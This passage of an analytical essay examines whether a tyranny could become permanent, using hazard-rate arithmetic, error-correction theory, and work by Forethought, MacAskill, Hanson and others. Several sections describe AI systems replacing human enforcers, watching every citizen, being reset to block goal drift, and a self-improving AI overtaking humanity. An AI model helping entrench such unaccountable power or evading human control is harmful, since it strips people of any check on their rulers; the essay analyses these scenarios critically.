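| Times each bit is stored | Expected result after a billion years |
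|---|---|
| 1 | Each bit has only a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | About two million errors in the whole petabyte |
| 5 | A 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

Surviving larger accidents, such as an earthquake that wrecks a data centre, requires copies in different places. If each of five sites had a 0.1% chance of failing on any day, and its owners replaced it within a day, there would be a 99.96% chance that at least one site was working at all times for a billion years. Storing one petabyte five times at each of five sites takes 25 petabytes in total. Storing data 25 times over might be a heavy burden for all of a civilisation's data, but not for the few files that define its goals.

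With a fixed number of copies, the data will still disappear eventually, but on these figures they would last trillions of years on average, so they could be effectively permanent.

Repetition is a wasteful way to correct errors in long messages. If noise flips 1% of bits at random, storing every bit three times still leaves about three errors in every 10,000 bits. The mathematician Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem, proved in 1948, implies that a suitable code can make the chance of any error as small as one likes with only about 9% more storage than the unprotected message needs. Such a code spreads each piece of information over a long block, so that a decoder can use the rest of the block to identify flipped bits. The theorem doesn't provide a way to construct these codes, but Forethought notes that the best modern ones come close to its limit.

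### Correcting errors in computation

Computation is harder to protect than storage, because a mistake at one step feeds into the next. John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, studied this problem in *Probabilistic Logics* (1956). He began with a memory cell that has a small chance ε of flipping in each cycle. If ε is 0.5%, the cell has a 68% chance of holding the right value after 100 cycles and about a 50% chance after 1,000.

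His first remedy was to run each step on three machines and pass on the majority's answer. If each machine is wrong with probability η, and the device that counts the votes fails with probability ε, the new chance of error is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

When ε is below 1/6, repeated voting keeps the error rate stable, at a level only slightly above ε if ε is small. When ε is 1/6 or more, errors build up faster than the votes can remove them, and the output eventually becomes no better than a coin toss. So redundancy works only if the parts are already fairly reliable.

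To get the error rate below a chosen level, von Neumann sent each signal along a bundle of many lines and read the bundle as a whole. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, the chance of a malfunction is about 3% for a bundle of 1,000 lines, six in a million for 5,000 and three in ten billion for 10,000. He conjectured that the number of lines needed to store information for s steps grows only as the logarithm of s, as does the number of copies in Sandberg and Armstrong's scheme.

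Later results on cellular automata, grids of simple cells that update by fixed rules, support the same pattern. *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* describes a noisy grid that can store one bit for a time that grows exponentially with the grid's size. *Information contraction in noisy binary neural networks and its implications* (2021) shows that this time can't grow faster than exponentially. A noisy memory of any fixed size therefore eventually loses its information, and one meant to last forever has to keep growing at least logarithmically with time.

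Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried voting on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and the model had to get every one right. Its error rate was around one in a thousand, so a single attempt would have contained about a thousand mistakes. The researchers asked for each move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and the system finished without an error. If a single answer is right with probability p and the required lead is v votes, the chance that the wrong answer wins is at most

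1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^v).

With p at 99.9% and a lead of three, the chance of an error is one in a billion per move, or about 0.1% over the whole task. The required lead again grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

### Risks that strike every copy

These calculations assume that failures are independent, which von Neumann called unrealistic. A common-mode risk, which strikes all the copies at once, adds its own hazard to the chance that they all fail separately. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance per year of disappearing by itself, and an event that would destroy every copy has a one-in-a-million chance per year.

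| Copies | Yearly chance that all fail separately | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 years |
| 3 | 0.1% | 999 years |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 500,000 years |
| 7 | 1 in 10 million | 909,000 years |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 999,900 years |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1,000,000 years |

After about the seventh copy, further copies add almost nothing. The mean time to loss can never exceed a million years, and the chance of permanence is zero even if the number of copies grows without limit. Eubanks gives the example of a comet that wipes out a whole planet. More copies on the same planet do not reduce that risk.

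One in a million a year is also realistic, since it matches Ord's estimate of the existential risk from natural disasters, about one in 10,000 per century, which Forethought cites. Forethought expects an institution run by machines to face a lower risk, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking the sun with dust, and machines could run on nuclear power. A lower risk would raise the limit on the mean duration but not remove it.

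Partial correlation is much less serious. If some of the copies always fail together, Sandberg and Armstrong count them as one, so 40 copies with half of them linked are as safe as 21 independent ones. The system that detects and replaces lost copies is a more worrying shared weakness, because a fault in it could stop all repairs. They suggest running several independent repair systems, whose number would also grow logarithmically, and a further system to repair those. But they concede that beyond some point outside risks that affect all the copies at once will dominate, and adding more copies will not help.

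Engineers have measured a limit of this kind in quantum computers, which store information in fragile elements called qubits. Google Quantum AI's *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reports an experiment that spread information over more and more qubits. At first, each step up in size cut the error rate by a factor of 8.4, but the rate then levelled out at about one error per ten billion cycles. About once an hour, a burst of errors struck some 30 neighbouring qubits together, and the larger groups of qubits could not correct it.

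An earlier Google machine could not get its error rate below about one in a million, because bursts of errors occurred every ten seconds or so. The team credits a hardware change with reducing these bursts. *Quantum Technologies* (2026) describes another hardware change that reduced one kind of correlated error about a hundredfold. Engineers can therefore lower a common-mode risk by finding and addressing its cause. To make permanence possible, they would have to keep doing this forever, and each new cause may be harder to find. Google's team, for example, did not yet know what caused the hourly bursts.

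Voting among AI systems has a similar weakness. Meyerson and colleagues found that the model's first two answers were both wrong on more moves than would be expected if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. They reduced the problem by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted. Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors.

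In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the others often outvoted it. An institution that relied on such votes to protect its founding goals could confidently preserve a mistake that most of the voters shared.

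### Why a preserved text is not a preserved regime

Copying makes something last only if the survival of one copy counts as the survival of the whole. This is true of a text but not, as Eubanks notes, of an original oil painting. It isn't true of a government either. Copies of the Soviet constitution survive in libraries around the world, but the Soviet Union ended in 1991. A regime ends when people stop obeying it, even if every copy of its laws and doctrines is intact.

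A text may also fail to preserve its authors' goals. Forethought gives the example of the Bible, which has survived very well but doesn't show what its authors would have thought about moral problems created by new technology. Forethought proposes storing whole minds, either as detailed emulations of human brains or as AI systems that have studied the founders' views, and consulting them about new cases. This would preserve far more than writing can, but error correction protects only against accidental damage, and a system that learns might change its goals while processing every bit correctly. A perfectly preserved founder would also have no power unless someone carried out the founder's decisions.

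Storage also needs an institution to maintain it. The billion-year estimate assumes that a working civilisation supplies electricity, replaces worn-out hardware and notices within a day when a site fails. If the regime falls, its successors may stop the repairs or try to destroy every copy. Deliberate destruction is a common-mode risk because anyone trying to erase a doctrine will look for all the copies, however far apart they are.

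A regime could try to copy itself as well as its texts, by dividing its territory into provinces that could each rebuild the others. This would make it safer only if it could stop a rebellion in one province from spreading. Suppose ten provinces each have an independent 0.1% chance of rebelling successfully in a given year. If the regime survives as long as it holds any one of them, its yearly risk is one in 10^30. But if one free province is enough to bring down the regime in the rest, by sheltering exiles or setting an example, the yearly risk is about 1%, ten times the risk with a single province.

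The end of communist rule in Eastern Europe shows that such copies can be far from independent. One-party rule ended in six countries of the region within about a year, in 1989 and 1990. If six governments each had an independent 2% chance of falling in any year, all six would fall in the same year about once in 16 billion years. Most of the governments that fell had relied on the threat of Soviet intervention to stay in power, and they lost that protection at the same time.

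## Can a ruling power keep lowering its own risk of falling?

Copies of its laws cannot keep a regime in power, so it has to reduce the dangers that brought down earlier governments. Caplan and Forethought review these dangers and argue that future rulers could remove many of them. MacAskill adds that rulers could do this in stages, using each period of security to prepare a longer one.

Removing one danger lowers the hazard only once. A permanent regime would need rulers who went on finding improvements and went on wanting them.

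### Removing the causes of collapse

Foreign powers have ended many regimes. Forethought cites the Aztec empire, which lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime without invading. Japan gave up guns almost completely while isolated, but its government decided to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their system when they saw how much better people lived abroad.

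A world government would face neither danger. Forethought claims only that a large enough part of the world could create one if it wanted to, not that one will arise. World government has been technically possible for only a short time, so the fact that none has existed yet is weak evidence about whether one will.

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes another way to remove the threat of invasion. If defending territory took far fewer resources than attacking it, several powers could each keep theirs indefinitely. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill suggests the advantage might last if the territories were separate star systems. Strong defences would stop invasions, but people could still learn that others lived better elsewhere, which is the danger Caplan describes.

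Caplan takes succession more seriously than any other problem. In the Econlib extracts, he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao died. A reader quoted in a later Econlib discussion summarizes Caplan as saying that Stalin's successors, ending with Gorbachev, suffered a "loss of nerve". Caplan therefore sees any technology that helps with succession as a great danger.

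Life extension would be one such technology, and genetic screening might be another. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Caplan supposes that screening for personality traits becomes cheap and accurate. He raises his estimate of the risk of a thousand-year world tyranny from 5% to 10% if governments regulate the screening extensively, presumably because they could select for obedience, and lowers it to 3% if people keep their reproductive freedom.

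New inventions can also undermine a regime by favouring people with different values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Forethought expects this danger to disappear at technological maturity, when society has invented every major technology. An already dominant regime might be safe much earlier, because a new invention would be unlikely to give a powerless group enough advantage to overtake it. A regime could also ban further invention, which would combine lasting tyranny with lasting stagnation.

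The remaining threat is revolt. Many revolts succeed because soldiers or police join them or decline to stop them. Forethought argues that a regime could prevent this by replacing its human supporters with AI systems that share its goals. Rebels would then have to defeat the regime's forces outright, which would be very hard if the regime were far stronger.

### Would dictators last much longer if they did not age?

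Rulers have often looked for ways to live longer. 80,000 Hours, drawing on MacAskill's book, mentions Chinese emperors who took elixirs that probably contained poisons such as lead. Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, received blood transfusions from young Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions in state money on research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

Success might have helped them less than they hoped. Forethought cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, co-author of the paper on backup copies, which found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer than the actual average of about 12 years. Sandberg used records of political leaders to estimate how age affects the chance of losing power, then modelled a world in which leaders don't age.

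The gain is small because other causes account for most of the hazard. If the hazards are constant, an average reign of 12 years implies a total hazard of 8.3% a year, and an average of 16 years implies 6.25%. Ageing accounts for the difference, about a quarter of the total. Sandberg explains that relatively few dictators die at home in bed and most fall to ambitious people around them. At a constant 6.25% a year, an ageless dictator would have about a one in 500 chance of lasting a century.

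Sandberg also found that a dictator's risk is high at first, then drops, stays low for a while and slowly rises again. He attributes the early drop to dictators getting rid of their competitors. If he is right, these rulers lowered their own hazard, but the sorting effect could produce the same drop if weak dictators fall first.

Ageing still matters for permanence. If a dictator removed every danger except ageing, the average time in power would be 48 years by the same figures, and no dictator could rule for longer than a human lifespan. Removing any one danger extends a dictator's rule only a little while others remain, but removing the last one could extend it enormously.

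An average also gives little information about unusual cases. Suppose 2% of ageless dictators could hold power for a thousand years. They alone would raise the average by about 20 years, but no one could identify them from the historical records, because every dictator in the records aged.

Most regimes survive their ruler's death, at least for a while. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, and found that the regime was still in place through the following year in 87% of cases (*When dictators die, stability reigns*, 2016). But if a ruler died every 20 years and each death carried a 13% chance of collapse, the regime would have about a one in 1,000 chance of surviving the 50 deaths in a millennium, even if nothing else threatened it.

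This count also leaves out the effect of succession that concerns Caplan. Stalin and Mao both died in office during the period, and each regime became less oppressive afterward, but both count as survivors because their parties stayed in power. If exit means the end of totalitarian rule rather than the fall of the ruling party, successions are more dangerous to a regime than the 13% suggests.

Dictators as a group seem to be holding on to power for longer. Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, finds that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. The explanations he considers include better medicine and better strategies for staying in power. Only better strategies would mean that dictators had learned to make their own removal less likely.

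### Government by AI

Forethought's case for extreme stability depends on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which it means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. AGI could reduce several political hazards. It doesn't age, so a regime could avoid successions by handing control to it. It could also staff the army, the police and the civil service, so the regime would no longer depend on people who might change sides. Military leaders have sometimes refused orders they considered unjust or tyrannical, as 80,000 Hours notes, and autonomous weapons would remove that check.

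AGI would also make surveillance much cheaper. Forethought considers an extreme scheme in which a separate loyal AI system constantly watches each person. In 2022, eight specialised chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, the scheme would cost about $88,000 per person per year. But computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would fall below $2,500 per person per year within twenty years.

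Forethought doubts that a dominant government would need to go so far. The government would have to stop others from acquiring weapons that could threaten it, and from escaping into unclaimed parts of space to build a rival power. It might also have to suppress some ideas, but only if they could affect the AI systems it relied on. Forethought is most uncertain about computer security, because a single hack might do more damage in a highly centralised world.

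MacAskill describes how a government could make a constitution last. The government would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal, then give the AGI the power to do so. It would store copies of the AGI in several places. As working systems learned and changed, the government would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to a supreme court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

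The recipe requires solving the alignment problem, which is making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Nobody has solved it. Forethought argues that a dominant government would need to solve only an easier version. The government could make do with AI of about human ability, could spend heavily on studying each system because it would have no competitors, and might accept AI goals close but not identical to its own.

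Forethought suggests several precautions against changes of goal that error correction cannot prevent:

- The government could frequently reset its systems to an earlier state that it had tested thoroughly.
- Systems that had learned little could supervise those that had learned a lot.
- For important decisions, it could start up many fresh copies of the original system, give them the evidence in different orders and let them discuss the answer.
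- If an argument kept unsettling its systems, it could stop them from encountering that argument again.

A very cautious government might go further and stop all philosophical and technological progress, so that no problem would arise that the designers of its systems hadn't considered. Such a society could be extremely stable. But if it stopped progress before it could leave Earth, it would end in one or two billion years, when the ageing sun made the planet uninhabitable.

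People could become more predictable too. MacAskill expects that AGI will eventually let parents or governments choose the next generation's preferences. He argues that a dictatorship's subjects would then probably support it, because someone would have designed them to. The government wouldn't need mass surveillance if it knew that nobody would ever rebel.

### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

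A regime would not need all of this technology at the start. Forethought points out that rulers could begin with enough stability to last a few decades, then spend those decades learning how to last a few centuries. That would spread the cost over time, give the technology time to improve and let rulers put off deciding exactly what they wanted to preserve.

MacAskill calls a version of this process "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government are very likely to hold power for ten years. During that time, they make it very likely that they will hold power for another 20. They use those 20 years to secure another 40, and so on.

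He gives no figure for "very likely". Suppose that it means 95%, so that the regime has a 5% chance of falling in every stage. Because each stage is twice as long as the one before, the regime's age after n stages is

10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years,

and its chance of lasting that long is 0.95ⁿ. It passes the million-year mark during the seventeenth stage and the billion-year mark during the twenty-seventh. So it has about a 42% chance of lasting a million years and a 25% chance of lasting a billion. Half of such regimes would still be standing after about 120,000 years.

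All of them would eventually fall, however. The regime accumulates the same amount of hazard, −ln(0.95) or about 0.051, each time its age roughly doubles. Dividing this by ln(2) gives a yearly hazard of approximately

0.074 / t.

This is the border case from earlier, with c = 0.074. The regime is certain to fall eventually, though its average duration is infinite. A thousand-year-old regime has about a 0.007% chance of falling in the next year, and at a million years old the chance is a thousand times smaller.

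To have some chance of lasting forever, the regime must make each stage both longer and safer than the last. The table compares different assumptions about the chance of failure.

| Chance of falling in each stage | Survives 7 stages (1,270 years) | Survives 17 stages (1.3 million years) | Survives 27 stages (1.3 billion years) | Never falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.8% | 1 in 131,000 | 1 in 134 million | 0 |
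| 20% every time | 21% | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 5% every time | 70% | 42% | 25% | 0 |
| 5% divided by the number of the stage | 88% | 84% | 82% | 0 |
| 5%, halving each time | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If each stage lasts twice as long as the one before and carries half the chance of failure, the yearly hazard drops to a quarter from one stage to the next. The hazard then falls roughly as 1/t², where t is time, which is fast enough that the total hazard over all time is finite. About 90% of these regimes never fall.

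In physics, an object that reaches escape velocity never falls back. Only the regime in the last row meets that standard. MacAskill describes each stage as "very likely" to succeed, which fits the 5% row as well as it fits the last. His description therefore shows how a regime might last for an extraordinarily long time, but it doesn't establish that permanence is possible.

Even that result depends on the stages getting longer in proportion to the regime's age. If each stage were only ten years longer than the last (10, 20, 30 and so on), with the same 5% chance of failure in each, the chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 49%. The chance of lasting a million years would be about one in nine billion.

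Past regimes didn't follow the doubling pattern with a 5% risk. If they had, about 70% would have lasted more than a thousand years, but only five of Ciliberti's 168 empires did. Many rulers have had ten secure years, and some dynasties have had a century, without being able to use that security to stay in power much longer. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on technology giving future rulers an ability that earlier ones lacked. He thinks AGI may arrive soon enough for a government formed today to reach lock-in escape velocity, even though the tools for indefinite rule don't yet exist.

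Entrenchment might also deepen without anyone planning it. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) describes a group that at first only secures its hold on power and later begins to fix particular laws or values. His longer paper suggests that America's founders might turn out to have begun such a process. Their constitution has preserved some of their values for more than two centuries, and those values could last much longer if the United States led the development of AGI and built AI-enforced institutions around them.

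### Why would rulers keep investing in stability?

Jacob Watts, a reader of MacAskill's post, objected that the argument seems to hold the government's motives constant. It explains how a government can use power to gain more, but each new stage also requires people who want to continue.

MacAskill replies to this kind of doubt in *Persistent Path-Dependence* by listing rulers who tried to eliminate rival beliefs. Pope Innocent III, for example, launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. This is good evidence that rulers want to eliminate rivals, but not that doing so keeps them secure for long. Within two centuries of the sect's disappearance, the Church faced a much larger revolt from Protestants, who were helped by the printing press.

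MacAskill also argues that almost any goal gives a ruler a reason to stay in power, since power helps to achieve it. Giving up power may even seem irresponsible if fascists or communists might take over. A ruler who has just secured ten more years in power has the same reasons to want the next twenty.

For a mortal ruler who cares only about himself, however, those reasons get weaker as he becomes safer. Suppose he expects to live another 30 years. At a hazard of 1% a year, he has a 26% chance of losing power in that time. Cutting the hazard to 0.1% reduces this chance to 3%, a large gain. Cutting it to 0.01% lowers his chance of losing power by less than three more percentage points, and a further tenfold cut lowers it by less than a third of a point. He has little reason to pursue the very low hazards that his regime would need to last for millennia.

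An ageless ruler has a much stronger incentive to keep lowering his risk. As his hazard falls from 1% to 0.1% and then to 0.01%, his expected time in power grows from 100 years to 1,000 and then to 10,000. Ending ageing would add four years to the average dictator's rule, but its more important effect might be to give secure dictators a reason to keep making themselves safer. MacAskill similarly suggests that people with indefinite lifespans could want to preserve the existing order out of self-interest alone.

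Rulers might also need to invest heavily in stability just to stay in power for an ordinary lifetime. Forethought expects AGI to speed up technological and social change, so wars and shifts of power that once took decades might happen within a few years. Leaders could respond with stronger surveillance and central enforcement of international agreements. MacAskill adds that some of these measures would reduce real dangers, such as easily made biological weapons. Once a government had paid for the system, it might be able to extend its rule much longer at little extra cost.

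AGI could make a government rich enough to afford this. Forethought argues that stability becomes more attractive when people can have it without giving up a high standard of living. It sees disagreement between powerful groups as a larger obstacle than cost, but thinks AI might help with that too. Rivals could design AI systems together to enforce a compromise, so each side would have less reason to fear that the other would break it.

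These motives might still fail. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might give up power or reconsider his values, though he thinks this is less likely if the dictator never has to face opposing arguments. Repression can also make a government less competent. The more a dictator has to lose, the more he may prefer loyal officials to capable ones, and the more likely he is to make a disastrous mistake.

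Even a small chance that leaders will decide to relax their control matters if it never shrinks. The regime in the last row of the table has a 90% chance of never falling. If its leaders also had a 2% chance of relaxing their control in every stage, its chance of lasting more than a million years would drop to 64%, more than a billion years to 52%, and forever to zero. The proposals for AI-run institutions are therefore important to the case for permanence, because they are meant to keep the government's motives from changing as well as increase its power.

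### Possible is not the same as likely

Forethought argues mainly that extreme stability is feasible, and discusses only briefly whether anyone would choose it. Perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution they could never change, or people might reach similar moral views after enough thought, no matter who held power first. But society might become stable without much deliberate effort if it reached technological maturity, people stopped ageing and AI systems could reliably pursue any goal.

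Forethought is most confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because such a civilisation could give up growth and new technology for the sake of stability. Forethought considers the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid. It is less sure that AI systems would keep the same goals, because it cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

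For much longer periods, Forethought sees alien civilisations as the most likely source of disruption. Leaving them aside, it thinks it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that its arguments support a probability of at least 20%. Both probabilities are for whether such a society is possible, not whether one will arise. Forethought does not claim that a society could last forever, since the universe will eventually run out of usable resources.

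In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his paper, MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will begin within ten years at more than one in three. He is "not very confident" that the mechanisms he describes will appear in our lifetimes, but he thinks they are likely enough to be worth preparing for. In the paper, he expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future could be. That figure covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, so it is not an estimate of the risk of tyranny.

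80,000 Hours is more doubtful about tyranny in particular. It gives a leader who has the technology and tries to use it only a 5% chance of success, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. It also points out that new technology could help resistance movements by making information easier to share.

Forethought applies the sceptic's arithmetic in the opposite direction, which gives it one general reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will enter one sooner or later. At 0.01% a year, for example, it would probably do so within 7,000 years. The stable state needn't be a tyranny, and Forethought thinks some kinds of stability, such as lasting protection for human rights, might be good.

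This argument assumes that permanent states exist. If every regime faced some minimum yearly risk of falling, society would enter and leave long tyrannies without ever being stuck in one. But if permanent states exist, society has a chance of avoiding them forever only if the yearly risk of entering one falls fast enough that the risks over all future years add up to a finite total. Avoiding them forever would itself be a permanent condition of the kind the sceptic doubts.

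## What could keep the risk of exit above a fixed floor?

A tyranny that always faces some minimum yearly risk of falling cannot last forever, however well its rulers deal with their other problems. This minimum is called a hazard floor. To show that one exists, a sceptic of permanent tyranny needs to show only that there is one danger to the regime that nobody can reduce below some fixed level.

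### One irreducible risk

Suppose that a regime's hazard is always at least f. By time t its cumulative hazard is at least f × t, so its chance of still being in power is at most

e^(−ft).

The area under this curve is 1/f, so the regime's expected duration is at most 1/f years. A floor of 0.1% a year limits the expected duration to 1,000 years, and a floor of one in a million a year limits it to a million years.

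Eubanks points out that anything meant to last forever must get rid of all its constant risks of destruction, "leaving only ones that continue to decline".

The earlier regime, whose hazard starts at 1% a year and shrinks by 1% of its value each year, has a 37% chance of never falling. Suppose it also faces one danger that its rulers can't reduce, with a 0.01% chance each year of bringing them down. Its chance of lasting a thousand years drops only slightly, to 33%. Its chance of lasting ten thousand years is 13.5%, a hundred thousand years about one in 60,000, and forever zero.

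A very low floor gives little comfort. If the annual risk of exit never falls below one in a billion, a regime could still have a 99.9% chance of lasting a million years.

### Can a population outmanoeuvre a fixed ruler?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubts that any reproducing species could stay under the same oppression for more than a hundred generations. In an EA Forum discussion, *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, he argues that any inherited trait that helps people have more children under a tyranny will spread, so the rulers will face a population whose psychology keeps changing. He adds that a ruling family would change too, and that genetic reshuffling in each generation and a few bad choices of spouse usually ruin a dynasty's plans quite quickly.

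Readers replied that an AI ruler wouldn't have these problems. Miller answered that an AI with fixed values and priorities would be "static and brittle", and its subjects would sooner or later stumble on tricks that weaken its control, as gazelles would escape from a cheetah that could never adapt to their tactics. An AI whose values and priorities can change might keep up with its subjects, but its rule would no longer be permanent in its goals or nature.

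Genetic change alone is probably too slow to keep the risk of exit above a fixed floor. Suppose one person in a thousand inherits a trait that makes them harder to control, and these people have 1% more surviving children than everyone else. If children simply inherit the trait from their parents, it will take about 700 generations, or some 17,000 years, to reach half the population. Even with a 10% advantage it would take about 1,800 years, which is longer than Caplan's thousand-year threshold. Rebelliousness also might not be the trait that spreads. A government that punished rebels and their families would be selecting for obedience, and one reader suggested that it could go further by using genetic engineering to make people docile or by controlling who has children.

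People can also learn new tactics within a lifetime, which seems a more serious threat to a fixed ruler. The main reply is that the ruler might be far ahead of them. Another reader pointed out that other mammals don't seem to be in any consequential evolutionary race with humans, and that AI might change too quickly for humans to keep up.

Forethought relies on a similar gap in power. A serious attempt to overthrow a dominant government would probably need a long series of suspicious actions, and loyal AI systems could watch for each one. If a plot takes ten steps and each has an independent 50% chance of escaping notice, about one plot in a thousand succeeds. That would not protect a government that faced a thousand plots a year. If each step instead has an independent 10% chance of escaping notice, one plot in ten billion succeeds, and a thousand plots a year create a yearly hazard of one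 in ten million.

That hazard is very low but still constant. For it to keep falling, the government's ability to catch plots would have to improve faster than the plotters' ability to hide them. Forethought expects the government to learn from every mistake it notices. It also thinks the government might have to ban any AI more capable than its own, because its own systems might not understand what a more capable one was doing.

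A reader offered multicellular animals as a precedent for lasting control. For several hundred million years, these animals have stopped most of their cells from rebelling, which is roughly what cells do in cancer. But that control does fail in individual bodies, and lineages have lasted by replacing old bodies with new ones. A single world government would be more like one body than a lineage, so the precedent is weaker support for permanent control than it seems.

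Miller's other alternative, a ruler that adapts, threatens permanence only if adapting means giving up what made the regime oppressive. Miller notes that the Chinese Communist Party has moved from Mao's central planning to Deng's economic liberalisation and then to Xi's nationalism while remaining in power. Another reader replied that the party's claim to unlimited power had never changed. The party has exited several times if exit means the end of a particular programme, but never if it means the end of one-party rule. An AI ruler could likewise keep changing its methods without changing its goals, unless learning new methods tended to change its goals too.

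### Rivals and decay

The economist Robin Hanson raised different objections in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review published on the day *What We Owe the Future* came out. MacAskill's case for lock-in relies on AI systems that never die. Hanson replies that being immortal doesn't give anyone control of the world, since it is easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. Bacteria, which biologists thought were immortal until recently, compete with one another.

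Immortality doesn't keep values stable either. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die, but Hanson says it "consistently rots". One of his readers added that companies seem to age much like organisms, as founders leave, bureaucracy grows and success makes people complacent.

If institutions decay like this, a regime's hazard might start to rise rather than just level off. Whether a government run by AI would decay depends on the cause. Software often stops working because the hardware and other programs around it have changed, but a world government that controlled all of these could leave them unchanged. Software also gets worse when people keep modifying it, but the government could restore the original version. A government with a serious rival could do neither, because it has to keep modernising or fall behind.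 Decay is therefore a much stronger source of exit when governments still have competitors.

Hanson thinks only one scenario in MacAskill's book comes close to ending competition. In it, a single AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of humanity combined, which Hanson has long considered unlikely. His objection is partly about whether a world tyranny will arise, which is a separate question from how long it would last. If one arose some other way, having no rivals would protect it just as well.

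Hanson adds that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". Forethought also treats aliens as the most likely source of disruption, and accepts that they might already be stronger than humanity's descendants at first contact. But it puts the first sighting of another civilisation billions of years away, even on assumptions favourable to aliens.

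Contact with aliens would not produce a hazard floor, however, because the risk is close to zero for an extremely long time, then high for a while, and may later disappear. Forethought cites a prediction that in about 150 billion years space will have expanded so much that nobody can travel beyond a few dozen neighbouring galaxies. A government that controlled all of those would never meet an outsider again. If technology favours defenders, it might also survive any meetings before then. If a regime has a 50% chance of surviving all its encounters with aliens, those encounters halve its chance of permanence rather than reducing it to zero.

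### Natural disasters

Earthquakes, eruptions and asteroids don't depend on politics, so they seem like a better source of constant risk. If that risk is one in a million a year, as Ord estimates, and nobody could reduce it, it would limit a regime's expected duration to a million years.

Humanity's own record suggests that the natural risk of extinction is low. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a constant extinction rate μ, the chance of surviving that long is

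e^(−200,000μ).

"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" estimates limits on the yearly risk of natural extinction from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were one in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the paper treats such a high rate as almost impossible. At one in 87,000, the chance would be about 10%, so the true rate is probably lower. If the two-million-year record of the whole genus *Homo* is a fair guide, the yearly risk is probably below one in 870,000.

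Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used several models to test whether this calculation is biased because only survivors can make it. If intelligent observers take a long time to evolve, they will always find a long record of survival behind them, whatever the risk was. When the arrival of observers depends on a single chance step, correcting for this bias never raises the researchers' limits by more than a factor of about two. This is because, if the risk of extinction had been very high, the few species that produced observers would mostly have done so unusually early and would see a short record. The bias becomes severe only if observers need a long and nearly fixed amount of time to appear, which the researchers find implausible.

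These figures are of limited use to the sceptic, because they show only that natural extinction is unlikely to exceed a certain rate, whereas a hazard floor is a minimum rate. They also don't cover dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear and biological war. And a disaster might bring down a government without coming close to killing everyone, so the hazard to a regime could be higher than the hazard to the species.

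Forethought thinks that a prepared machine civilisation could reduce the natural risk much further. Besides using nuclear power, it could store enough energy to last through several years of darkness, and it could probably detect and deflect asteroids. Biological pandemics would not affect it. Computer viruses might, but digital error correction could make copying errors extremely rare, so they would be less likely to evolve as biological viruses do. Spreading to a few nearby solar systems would protect the civilisation from anything that happened to Earth, though messages between them would take a few years to arrive.

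Some disasters might still be beyond any preparation. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* considers what could wipe out all life on the planet, including the sort of event that high-energy particle collisions might set off. It concludes that an outside catastrophe is highly unlikely to do so in the next billion years. One possibility is a change in the nature of space itself that begins at a single point and spreads outwards. If such changes begin at a constant rate in each unit of space, the chance of escaping them until time t is

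e^(−(t/τ)^4),

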